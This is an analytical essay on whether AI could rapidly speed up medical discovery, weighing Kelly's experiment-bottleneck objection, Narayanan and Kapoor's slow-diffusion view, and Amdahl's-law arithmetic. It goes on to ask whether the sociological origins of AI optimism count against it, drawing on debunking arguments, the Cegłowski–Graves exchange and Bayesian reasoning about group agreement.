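- Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cell under study.
- Computer simulations shorten the wait only partly, because researchers still have to check them against real cells, which change at their own pace.

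In 2017 Kelly added that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. He accepted that simplified models help researchers discard bad ideas early. He also argued that an AI could not make itself godlike by thinking hard, since inventing better minds also takes data, experiments and failures. The argument is less convincing for AI than for biology, because AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. They may run short of computing power, but they don't have to wait for living things to grow.

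Kelly's conclusion is more modest than his tone suggests. In 2008 he hoped that a super-intelligent AI would speed up discovery significantly, and by 2017 he was certain of it. He denies only that the discoveries would come in the first minute, day or year. Amodei agrees, and lists the slowness of the outside world and the need for data among five factors that limit intelligence. Kelly's argument is therefore good against the Singularity Institute's story but much weaker against cures within ten years. To rule those out, he would need to estimate how many rounds of experiment a cure takes and how long each lasts, but he says only that immortality would need "many generations" of experiments.

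### Do clever people overrate cleverness?

Kelly also has a theory about why people make this mistake. In the 2017 article he remarks that the belief is popular with "a lot of guys who like to think". *The Thinkism Fallacy*, an undated post on his blog, expands on the remark, arguing that clever people attribute their own success to their intelligence and conclude that more intelligence would bring more success in everything. Kelly thinks they are wrong even about science, where an imaginative or stubborn researcher often succeeds when the cleverest one doesn't.

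This theory connects his objection to the sociological critique. If companies and investors select people for cleverness, those people could all overrate it without having read the same science fiction or gone to the same parties. But Kelly offers no evidence beyond his own impressions. It would help to know whether people who succeeded through persistence or charm overrate those qualities just as much, and whether AI researchers overrate intelligence more than equally clever surgeons do. People on the other side speculate about motives too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that a well-known sceptical essay remains popular mainly because readers want it to be true.

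Kelly's list of what intelligence lacks is more useful than his theory about the people who admire it. He names imagination, perseverance, intuition, data, experience and context, and expects humans to supply some of them. But a program doesn't get bored, and imagination is arguably part of what Amodei means by a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". Kelly is clearly right if intelligence means what IQ tests measure, but few people disagree with him about that. If it covers everything a great scientist does at a desk, only data and experience are still missing, and those come from contact with the world.

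Kelly has another objection to the word. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels, for example, remember where they left thousands of acorns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in his book *Human Compatible*, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes at length. He points out that a machine could surpass people in every dimension that matters, and argues that it wouldn't need to. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them.

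Russell is right that a creature can be far more capable overall without being better at everything. But he was writing about whether AI could be dangerous, and his reply doesn't address the argument about experiments. His example also helps Kelly a little. People 50,000 years ago had no antibiotics, though their brains were probably much like ours. Their descendants needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, tools and trade to make any. An optimist can answer that AI starts with most of that knowledge already written down.

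### From a working model to a changed workplace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on how fast people can put AI to use than on how fast it can discover things. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will spread over decades, like electricity or the internet. They still expect profound changes, and complain that only people in Silicon Valley could mistake them for sceptics.

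Their framework divides progress into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with large language models, a code editor that uses them, and people who build simple apps with the editor. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up how organisations and laws adapt.

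The step from method to product is slow partly because a model that usually gets the right answer may still be hard to rely on. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, while the other fails at random. A company can send the foreign invoices to a person and trust the first agent with the rest, but somebody has to check all the second agent's work. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have since coauthored a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

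Once a product exists, people have to learn what it is good for. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion" in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. These figures are more than a year old, and they show how far use can lag behind access, but not that it always will. OpenAI later sharply raised the use of thinking models by having ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

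Organisations and laws change even more slowly and less predictably, because many people have to agree to the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can already see the harm caused by the delay without the help of more intelligent machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor often find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up, because earlier waves of technology have already made those parts faster. The remaining parts are slow because of regulation or some other outside constraint. They also argue that competition can absorb the gains. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case write ten times as many pages, neither side is better off and the judge has more to read. They see a similar danger in research. In "Could AI slow science?" (July 2025), they examined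 what they call the "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce more without making more progress.

Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement. He co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to an AI that repeatedly improves itself, although they admitted in a footnote that such an AI would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Amodei now claims that this kind of self-improvement has begun. Even if he is right, AI that speeds up its own development would not by itself modernise air traffic control, but his claim makes their caveat more important than when they wrote it.

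### The electric factory

Economists who expect AI to spread slowly often cite the electrification of factories. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* summarises the classic study by the economic historian Paul David. Inventors had the electric dynamo in the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise to take full advantage of it.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines, so owners had to arrange the machines around the shaft. The Pioneer's *Why AI’s Productivity Gains Are Invisible in India’s Official Numbers* explains that owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and kept the old layout. The large gains came later, when they gave machines their own motors and could arrange them in the order of the work. This also required new buildings, skills and ways of running a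 business. The IMF (2025), in its magazine, finds that other technologies also required reorganisation. Steam power moved workers into factories, and computers required companies to reshape their administration.

An insurer that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its forms and approvals is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. This plausibly explains why a powerful technology can do little at first. But electrification was also slow because early motors were expensive, and engineers had to build power stations and networks before most factories could use them. AI companies also need power stations and data centres, but a customer who already has a computer can try a new model the same day.

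Unlike a dynamo, a sufficiently capable AI could also help redesign the workplace by advising managers, writing the new software and training staff. It could also help the start-ups that Amodei expects to displace slow firms. Electrification only partly supports his expectation, because owners of new factories could build around electricity from the start and the transition still took decades. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but wants other episodes to get equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Technology and productivity evidently don't follow one timetable, so we can't use a single case from the 1870s to predict how many years AI will need.

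### How much a bottleneck costs

Simple arithmetic shows why a huge increase in intelligence may have a small effect. Suppose that people spend a share *p* of a project's time on thinking, and that AI makes the thinking *s* times faster. If the original project takes one unit of time, the other work still takes 1 − *p*, while the thinking now takes *p*/*s*. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

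S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole program.

In an invented example, a drug project takes ten years, with three spent on thinking and seven on experiments, trials and approval, so *p* is 0.3. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the three years shrink to about 11 days, but the project still takes 7.03 years, making it only 1.42 times as fast. Instant thinking would save only those remaining 11 days. For quicker thinking alone to make the project ten times as fast, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of the original time.

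This is Kelly's objection in numbers, and it also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor care so much about which part of a job AI speeds up. But the formula accounts only for the time thinking takes, although thinking also determines what people do with the rest of their time. Suppose a company runs ten of these projects at once and one in ten yields a drug that works. If AI helps the company choose better candidates, so that three in ten succeed, the same number of trials yields three times as many drugs. This improvement doesn't show up in the formula, because no single project has become shorter.

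The table shows what happens when the company starts ten new projects each time the last ten finish.

| What AI changes | Years per project | Working drugs from ten projects | Drugs per year, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 7.03 | 1 | 1.42 |
| The same, and three in ten succeed | 7.03 | 3 | 4.27 |
| The same, and all other steps take half as long | 3.53 | 3 | 8.50 |

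In the last row the company is close to a tenfold gain, although each project still takes three and a half years. So Amodei does not need every step of medical research to become ten times faster, but he does need several kinds of improvement, and some are harder than others. Better selection can't raise the success rate above ten in ten. It also requires knowing how a molecule will behave in a human body, and drugs fail in trials largely because nobody knew. An AI could extract more from existing data than people have, but it would eventually run into the shortage that Kelly describes. Even if more drugs are developed, someone waiting for one particular cure will still wait seven years unless the slow steps become shorter.

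### Can intelligence shorten the slow steps?

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much evidence an intelligent agent needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can gather evidence faster than humans do now. It illustrates the first with inventions that people could have made much earlier. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but microscopes date only from modern times. A cleverer person might have seen how to use these things without new data, and might also learn from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand.

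These cases show that people overlook possibilities, as Amodei argues they do in biology, but not how often better thinking would have been enough. Ancient craftsmen may have lacked cheap cloth, or a reason to fly. We also notice the missed inventions that would have worked and forget the equally clever ideas that would have failed. A thinker without a laboratory could not have told the two apart.

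*Think Twice* offers four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more information out of it, run many at once and choose the most useful ones first. Drug companies already have machines that test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. An AI with enough robots could fill warehouses with these machines. But they have been common since the 1990s, and for years afterwards the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling. The companies had sped up a step that was not the bottleneck. Tests on cells in a dish don't predict well enough what a compound will do in a patient, so a warehouse full of these machines might mainly produce more candidates that fail later.

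*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived or matured within about six years. It guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, and suggests that an AI could imitate the causes, which included more researchers, harder work and closer cooperation. But the first cause it lists is military spending. The Manhattan Project gathered brilliant physicists, but it also built enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium. Similarly, the makers of the mRNA vaccines against COVID overlapped stages of testing that usually follow one another, and governments paid for production before the results were in. Slow steps can evidently be shortened a great deal, but in both cases much of the speedup came from money and political urgency.

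Matthew Graves took a different approach in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a reply to Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk. One of Cegłowski's arguments is named after *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American television comedy whose castaways never build a boat that gets them home, even though one of them is a brilliant professor. Cegłowski argues that a civilisation is powerful because many people pool their intelligence and experience, and that a genius alone can't do much.

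Graves thinks this is backwards, because computers can pool intelligence much more easily than people can. He suggests imagining a server farm with an Einstein on each circuit board, so that a single rack holds several villages of them. Software can be copied, so nobody has to recruit or train a new one. When one learns something, the others can have it almost at once, and they all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is much the same idea.

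This is a good answer to the claim that AI would be a lone genius, but a weaker answer to the castaways' other problems. They also had no steel, machine tools or shipyard, and a thousand more professors would not have supplied them. Copies of one system may also share blind spots, whereas people with different lives and training notice different things. Graves addresses the shortage of tools elsewhere in his reply, pointing out that an AI with an internet connection could trade shares, rent computers and hire people to do physical work. But if it hires a laboratory, it can get results only as fast as that laboratory works, and it has to wait for the same regulators as any other customer.

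Directing people could still help a lot. Much of the seven years in the drug example might be spent waiting for forms, for patients to enrol or for one team to hand over to another, and a tireless coordinator could shorten these waits without speeding up the biology. The time saved would depend on how much of the delay is administrative, which differs between diseases.

### A newer version: skill needs practice

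In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applies the objection to the making of capable AI itself. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre full of geniuses, largely cut off from the economy, would then work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that only the real world supplies the problems to practise on.

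Reed thinks AI became good at programming first because the internet holds vast amounts of actual code. For most other work, it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. A model that learns more efficiently from each example won't help if there are no examples, and Reed doubts that AI companies can simulate the missing ones, because they would already have to know how customers, voters or enemies will respond. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, where he prepares for weeks and his plan is useless within five minutes.

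The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed says that on a popular programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI that improved itself against such tests might look more and more intelligent to its makers but still fail in the outside world.

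Reed warns readers that his claims are "bombastic", and he calls a central one partly a guess. His argument also applies less well to the systems Amodei describes than to an isolated data centre, because those systems would get practice by ordering materials and directing experiments. But if Reed is right, slow diffusion delays both the benefits of powerful AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, and the arrival of AI that is good at anything besides code. The delay need not be long, because hundreds of millions of people already use these systems, and Reed himself suggests that AI companies may decide to take over whole industries, one at a time, partly to get the data.

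### What each side has to show

A new model can't settle this argument for or against Narayanan and Kapoor. They made this point themselves when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new readers in 2025, adding that a breakthrough the next day should not have driven those readers away. They need to show that organisations stay slow even when AI can do much of the adapting, and that new companies built around AI can't simply replace the slow ones. Their view is harder to test because they describe it as a prescription as well as a prediction, and think that some limits on AI should remain outside the system. If a medical regulator holds back an AI-designed drug for five years, the delay confirms their prediction but doesn't show that a better-designed regulator would have needed that long.

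Amodei has to show that AI can improve the steps that are slow today. If an AI designs a molecule in an afternoon, most of that speedup makes little difference in the drug example, because the other work still takes seven years. To meet his allowance of about a year per drug, that work would have to shrink about sevenfold. Better evidence would be AI-designed drugs that pass human trials much more often than others, or drugs so effective that a trial needs fewer patients and less time.

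Kelly needs to show that particular experiments cannot be shortened or replaced, and the strength of his case varies greatly between diseases. Doctors can usually tell within weeks whether an antibiotic has cured an infection, so waiting for patients to respond adds little to the length of a trial. His case is much stronger for ageing, because no trial that starts now can show within ten years whether a drug lets 50-year-olds live to 150. Researchers could avoid the wait if they found a reliable predictor of lifespan in the blood, but to confirm that it was reliable they would have to compare its predictions with how long people actually lived.

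## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Few readers can check whether AI will shorten the slow steps in medicine, but they can more easily find out who predicts it. Some critics suggest that knowing who predicts it is reason enough not to take the prediction seriously, because people in this technical community would believe in AI whatever the facts were. Philosophers have studied arguments of this kind for decades, mostly about morality and religion. Whether such an argument is sound depends on what the critic concludes from it and how much the critic knows about how the belief arose.

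### The critique as an argument

Critics seldom set out the steps. Put carefully, they are:

1. The community's culture causes its members to believe that AI will solve most of the world's large problems.
2. The culture would have this effect whether or not the belief was true.
3. The members' belief is therefore unjustified.

Philosophers call an argument that uses a belief's origin to cast doubt on it a debunking argument. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) examines the versions that use evolution to cast doubt on moral beliefs, but its analysis applies to any subject. Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off track" if it doesn't respond to the truth. Tossing a coin is off track, and so is the judgement of a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did. People who learn that they formed a belief this way should stop relying on it.

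A debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but this doesn't make the claim false or justify anyone in believing the opposite. Such an argument is easy to confuse with the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief false merely because of where it came from. Kahane illustrates the fallacy with a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis were right, anyone who wanted to reject those views would still have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons.

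Some people conclude that the causes of a belief never matter. FionnM, a reader commenting on an essay about AI by the American writer Freddie deBoer, agreed with most of it but objected when deBoer attributed AI utopianism to a psychological need to escape ordinary life. The writer C. S. Lewis called this move Bulverism, which means assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly. FionnM pointed out that anyone can make up such a story about any belief. For example, an atheist can say that Christians are afraid of death, and a Christian can say that atheists want to sin without fear of punishment.

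That is a good reason to distrust made-up stories, but FionnM went too far in also claiming that why people believe something is irrelevant. If a friend tells you it will rain and you then learn that he decided by tossing a coin, you lose your reason for expecting rain, though it may still rain. Most people's beliefs about AI depend on what others told them, so they too have reason to care how those others made up their minds.

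### Does the culture cause the belief?

Even a true account of what caused a belief may not count against it. Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

Remarks about AI researchers are often ambiguous in the same way. A critic may say that a researcher expects powerful AI only because she works at OpenAI. Her colleagues and her shares in the company may well have influenced her. But her job may also have let her test a new model months before the public could, in which case "because she works at OpenAI" could refer to her evidence as well as her bias.

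The debunking argument works only if the culture explains the belief so completely that evidence has no role. Showing that the culture contributed to the belief isn't enough, because the full history of any belief includes accidents. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. Similarly, a science fiction novel may lead a teenager to study AI without determining what she concludes from experiments ten years later.

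This is a problem for critics such as Farrell and Becker, who point out that people were predicting a Singularity long before today's AI existed. They have good evidence about where the idea began, but people may keep a belief for reasons other than the ones that led them to it. One person who picks up an idea for a bad reason may later find good ones. Another may want to keep the idea and accept any reason he finds. Both can give the same arguments, so the best way to tell them apart is to see whether they change their minds when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky's change from optimist to pessimist is a good sign that he responds to evidence.

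Kahane complains that authors in some fields propose a surprising cause for a view, start treating the proposal as established, and then consider the view discredited. Gebru and Torres documented the TESCREAL network more thoroughly than that, but they relied on writings and funding. Finding out what convinced a particular engineer would require asking her, and preferably comparing her with people who have the same training but different friends.

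### Would the culture cause it anyway?

An episode in physics provided a clear test of the second premise. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, and many other scientists reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. During a demonstration in the dark, Wood secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, and Blondlot went on reporting the same measurements. Whatever caused the reports did not depend on the rays.

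Nobody can test a forecast about the 2030s this way, but we can easily compare some of the pressures on forecasters. If a company head exaggerates what a coding tool can do, customers will complain within weeks, whereas a promise about distant cures can go unchecked for years, as deep hype does. So money is more likely to produce false beliefs about distant cures than about this year's products. A critic who treats all of a company's claims alike will be too hard on some and too easy on others.

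Since the community contains both hopeful and frightened people, its culture can at most explain why they expect enormous effects, not why some expect good ones. The culture may also partly guide people toward true beliefs. Rationalists often put numbers on their predictions, which makes mistakes harder to hide, though we would have to check their forecasting records to see whether this has made them more accurate. A critic needs to show only that the culture would *often* have produced the belief if it were false, but this supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the third step.

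### Where the reasons run out

Even if a debunking argument succeeds against an author, a reader may be justified in agreeing with him. Kahane distinguishes between whether someone's belief *is* justified and whether it *could* be. Suppose Amodei came to believe that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into a decade because he wanted it to be true, and thought of his reasons afterwards. His belief would be unjustified, but a biologist who read *Machines of Loving Grace*, checked the reasons and found them good could be justified in accepting his conclusion.

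People eventually run out of reasons for their beliefs, however, and in ethics they then rely on intuitions, such as the conviction that pain is bad in itself. Kahane thinks debunking arguments are most powerful at this point, since anyone who loses trust in the intuition has no other grounds for the belief.

Forecasts also contain intuitions. Amodei gives reasons why talent limits progress in biology, and a reader can examine each one. But when he settles on ten times the present speed rather than three or thirty, he is partly relying on an intuition about how the obstacles will be overcome. That intuition may come from years in laboratories or years among people who expect enormous change, and a reader can't examine it as he can an argument. The origin of the belief therefore matters much more here than it does for the claim that cells grow slowly. Kelly's hunch that immortality would take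 many generations of experiments deserves the same suspicion.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related point about agreement. Most people would rather have a great pain behind them than a smaller one ahead. Parfit thought this preference irrational and believed that evolution explains it. In his view, the explanation doesn't settle whether the preference is reasonable, but it does rule out the defence that so many people could hardly all be wrong, because evolution would have made them agree whether or not they were right. Kahane replies that this understates what debunking can do when people have only intuition to go on. But Parfit's narrower claim applies well to the dispute about AI. If a shared culture would have made AI researchers agree regardless of the truth, their agreement is no reason to think they are right.

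### True beliefs have social causes too

It would be odd if techno-optimism had no social causes. The British sociologist David Bloor argued in 1976 that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. *SOCI 325*, a set of course notes on the sociology of science, quotes this principle of symmetry along with three others: sociologists should look for the conditions that produce beliefs, explain rational and successful beliefs as well as irrational and failed ones, and be ready to apply their explanations to sociology itself.

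Blondlot's mistake shows why symmetry is sensible. Physicists accepted N-rays, which don't exist, only a few years after they accepted X-rays. In both cases a respected professor announced a discovery, journals published it and colleagues trusted him. A historian who explained belief in N-rays by the prestige of professors, and belief in X-rays only by the fact that X-rays are real, would miss how much the two episodes had in common.

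According to *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, sociologists of science widely accept both symmetry and the demand to explain successes as well as failures. Some philosophers object that if every belief counts as "social", calling a belief social is no longer very informative. People learn both careful checking and wishful thinking from a community, but only careful checking makes a belief more likely to be true. The difference mattered in the physicists' case. Anyone with the right tube and a photographic plate could produce an X-ray picture, while the observers of N-rays had to judge by eye whether a faint glow had become slightly brighter.

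So people with correct beliefs can also share friends, employers and favourite novels, and a critic who finds that AI optimists do still has to show that their community checks its claims badly. If he applies the principle to himself, as Bloor asked sociologists to do, he will find causes for his own doubts too. A scholar who studies the harms of AI has a professional interest in those harms being real. A biologist who has spent 30 years at the bench may not like to hear that software will do the same work in three, although she also learned there how long cells take to grow.

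### The visitors in robes

Maciej Cegłowski and Matthew Graves argued about the origin of beliefs more directly than almost anyone else in the AI debate. Cegłowski's *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) is the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016, and Graves replied for MIRI in 2017. They were arguing about the fear of superintelligence, the subject of Bostrom's book. But Cegłowski also mocked the hopes that go with it, counting four ways a believer could expect to live forever. He quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who said that many of the young men building AI felt it would spare them "all the messy stuff like politics and society".

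Cegłowski used to listen to a radio programme about conspiracies while driving home at night through the forests of Vermont. By the time he arrived, he was half convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him, and he concluded that he was very easy to persuade. He later found that Scott Alexander had drawn a similar lesson from reading crackpot histories. Each one convinced Alexander until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that he couldn't trust his own sense of a good argument in such subjects. He called this "epistemic learned helplessness".

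Cegłowski then asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour's talk, their case seems unanswerable. Listeners who judge the claim by these arguments are taking the inside view. To take the outside view, they would consider how similar claims, or the groups that make them, have fared. The visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so anyone judging from experience would conclude that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thought people should treat believers in superintelligence with some of the same caution, particularly because many of them are brilliant and can out-argue almost anyone.

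Cegłowski didn't rely on this alone. He also gave 11 objections to the substance of the argument for superintelligence, and he opened the talk with a case in which insiders deserved to be trusted. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski thinks they could be confident because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has similar laws for minds, and he compared the current study of minds to alchemy.

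Graves accepts part of the outside view. People have often expected the world to change completely within a few years and have nearly always been wrong, so he agrees that an idea's resemblance to a crank's is some evidence against it. But he denies that psychology and history can settle a question about machines. Many people have wrongly thought they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost money, while someone who studied the engineering might have won. Graves also imagines Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat is credited with saving a billion lives, predicting at the start of his career that it would do so. Someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully have made such a claim.

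Both men chose examples that suit them. We know that the UFO won't come and that the aeroplane will fly, so Cegłowski's outside view looks wise and Graves's sceptic looks foolish. In 1900 a person who bet against every inventor with a flying machine would have been wrong about the Wrights and right about nearly everyone else. AI researchers are harder to classify, because they have something in common with prophets, with company promoters and with engineers who built things that experts had called impossible. Each comparison suggests a different chance of success, and choosing among them requires looking at what the researchers have built, which is already part of the inside view.

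deBoer uses the outside view in a less insulting way. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, asks people to distrust the impulse to believe that they live in the most important time in history, because people have felt it again and again. Graves agrees that it would be surprising if our own time were so pivotal. But he mentions earlier turning points, including the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and says that enough evidence should eventually convince people who are living through one. deBoer's observation is therefore a reason to start from a low probability. It doesn't say how much evidence would be enough to raise it.

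### When a good argument makes its author irrelevant

Graves's most useful claim is that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Before you hear someone's reasons, it makes sense to consider whether he looks like an expert or a crank. After you have heard and understood them, his appearance should hardly matter. In the language of probability, once you know the argument, learning who made it does not change how likely the conclusion is:

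P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)

A geometry proof that you have checked line by line is the clearest case of a claim whose origin doesn't matter. Graves gives the example of two clowns, one of whom says that 2 + 2 = 4 and the other that 2 + 2 = 5. You can call both of them clowns, but you can derive a contradiction only from 2 + 2 = 5, so only that objection helps you find out who is right. Graves distrusts outside-view arguments because people can use them just as easily against unusual ideas that are true.

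His claim holds only if the listener can check the argument, and outsiders often can't. Amodei writes that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, but Anthropic and its rivals hold the best evidence on this. Readers have to take his word for it, so his interests and record matter again. Even when all the evidence is public, a layman may not be able to tell a good argument about protein chemistry from an equally convincing bad one, as Alexander found with crackpot history. Being convinced by an argument is weak evidence for its conclusion if the argument would have convinced you whether or not the conclusion was true.

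The claim also fails when a group passes on only the arguments that favour its side. Suppose a friend tosses a coin many times and tells you only about the heads. You can check that each report is accurate, but six reports of heads don't suggest that the coin is biased, because a fair coin would also have given him heads to report. A reader who hears six sound arguments for rapid cures is in a similar position if the same people found six sound arguments against and didn't mention them. This can happen without dishonesty, because in a mostly hopeful community more people will look for hopeful arguments, and readers will share the ones they like. An outsider should therefore look for the missing arguments, and can find many in Kelly or in Narayanan and Kapoor. Amodei does better than a pure advocate, since he lists five limits on his own thesis.

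Most people never examine the arguments themselves. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning, journalists asked little about where such claims come from and assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Prospect quotes, objects that this treats the industry's optimists and pessimists alike as experts while putting everyone else in a "sceptics box". She has a point, because someone who knows how to train a model may know little about hospitals, and curing a disease takes both kinds of knowledge. Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the fact that most of what we believe comes from what others tell us. Readers who can't check a claim need some way to decide whom to believe, so a sociological critique is relevant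 to them.

Besides making arguments, Graves says that his side looks "pretty good" from the outside, and in a footnote he names ten researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The list is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only cranks take superintelligence seriously. But it won't reassure a critic who suspects the community of convincing itself, because Sutskever and Legg both helped to found companies that set out to build superintelligence.

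### How much the group's agreement is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a group's belief should count. Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true, for example that AI will lead to cures for most major diseases within ten years. You then learn that a certain group believes it. What matters is how likely the group would be to believe it if it were true, compared with how likely it would be if it were false:

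P(true | group believes) = 0.2 × a / (0.2 × a + 0.8 × b)

Here *a* is the chance that the group would believe a true claim of this kind, and *b* is the chance that it would believe a false one. The numbers in this example are invented.

A group whose culture inclines it towards the belief might have *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6. The top of the fraction is then 0.18 and the bottom is 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66, so the group's agreement raises your estimate from 20% to only 27%. An independent group might be just as likely to accept a true claim but much less likely to accept a false one, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The bottom of the fraction then falls to 0.26, and that group's agreement raises your estimate to 69%.

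| The group | Believes it if true | Believes it if false | Your estimate if the group believes | Your estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to believe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| Believes whatever the facts are | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

The third row of the table shows the pure case of the debunking argument, where the culture would produce the belief just as readily if the claim were false. The group's belief is then no evidence either way, and your estimate returns to the 20% you started with. To push it lower, a critic would have to show that the group is *more* likely to believe such claims when they are false, which would be a strange bias, or give a reason that concerns medicine or machines. A successful sociological critique therefore weakens the community's testimony without showing that its claim is false.

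The last column shows that if a group inclined to believe in AI rejects a hopeful claim, your estimate should fall from 20% to 6%, a much larger change than its approval would have caused. So a reader should pay more attention when Amodei rejects the idea that AI will transform the world in days, or Hassabis says that researchers still need one or two big breakthroughs, than when either of them predicts cures. The same applies when a habitual sceptic admits that a new model has surprised him.

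The example also shows why it can be a mistake to count believers. If two independent groups both believe the claim, and each has the chances in the second row, your estimate rises to 95%. If the second group copied the first, it stays at 69%. A thousand engineers who read the same blogs and have lunch together may provide little more evidence than one of them. The robes and beads of Cegłowski's visitors don't count against their belief, but their speaking in unison matters because it suggests they probably didn't reach their conclusions separately.

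Critics and believers will disagree about whether *b* is 0.6 or 0.1. It would help to know how often the group has believed similar claims that turned out false, and whether outsiders who know the subject agree. Describing the culture more vividly can't settle the disagreement.

### Believers who were there before the culture

A group can also agree without having persuaded anyone if people who already hold the belief are more likely to join, which is called a selection effect. Kahane borrows an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about an imaginary machine that gives its user any pleasant experience he wants. Philosophers mostly agree that nobody should want to spend a lifetime in it, and that this refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Mulgan points out that many undergraduates aren't convinced. Few of these doubters go on to graduate school and fewer still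 become philosophers, so the profession's agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Self-selection can have a large effect. Imagine 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 expect AI to transform the world soon. Half of those 100 go to work for AI companies because they can't think of anything more important to do. Only 2% of the other 900 do the same. The companies end up with 50 believers and 18 doubters, so 74% of their engineers believe in the transformation, although only 10% of all engineers do. This happens without anyone changing their mind or being pressured. A journalist who interviewed only the companies' staff would get a very misleading idea of what engineers think.

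In this imaginary case the first premise of the sociological critique is false, because the companies' culture didn't cause the belief. But a critic can still discount the 74%, since it mostly reflects who applied for the jobs. The original 10% still needs explaining. Those 100 people may have read too much science fiction, or they may have looked at the evidence sooner than others. People who think medicine works are also more likely to become doctors, but few people doubt medicine for that reason.

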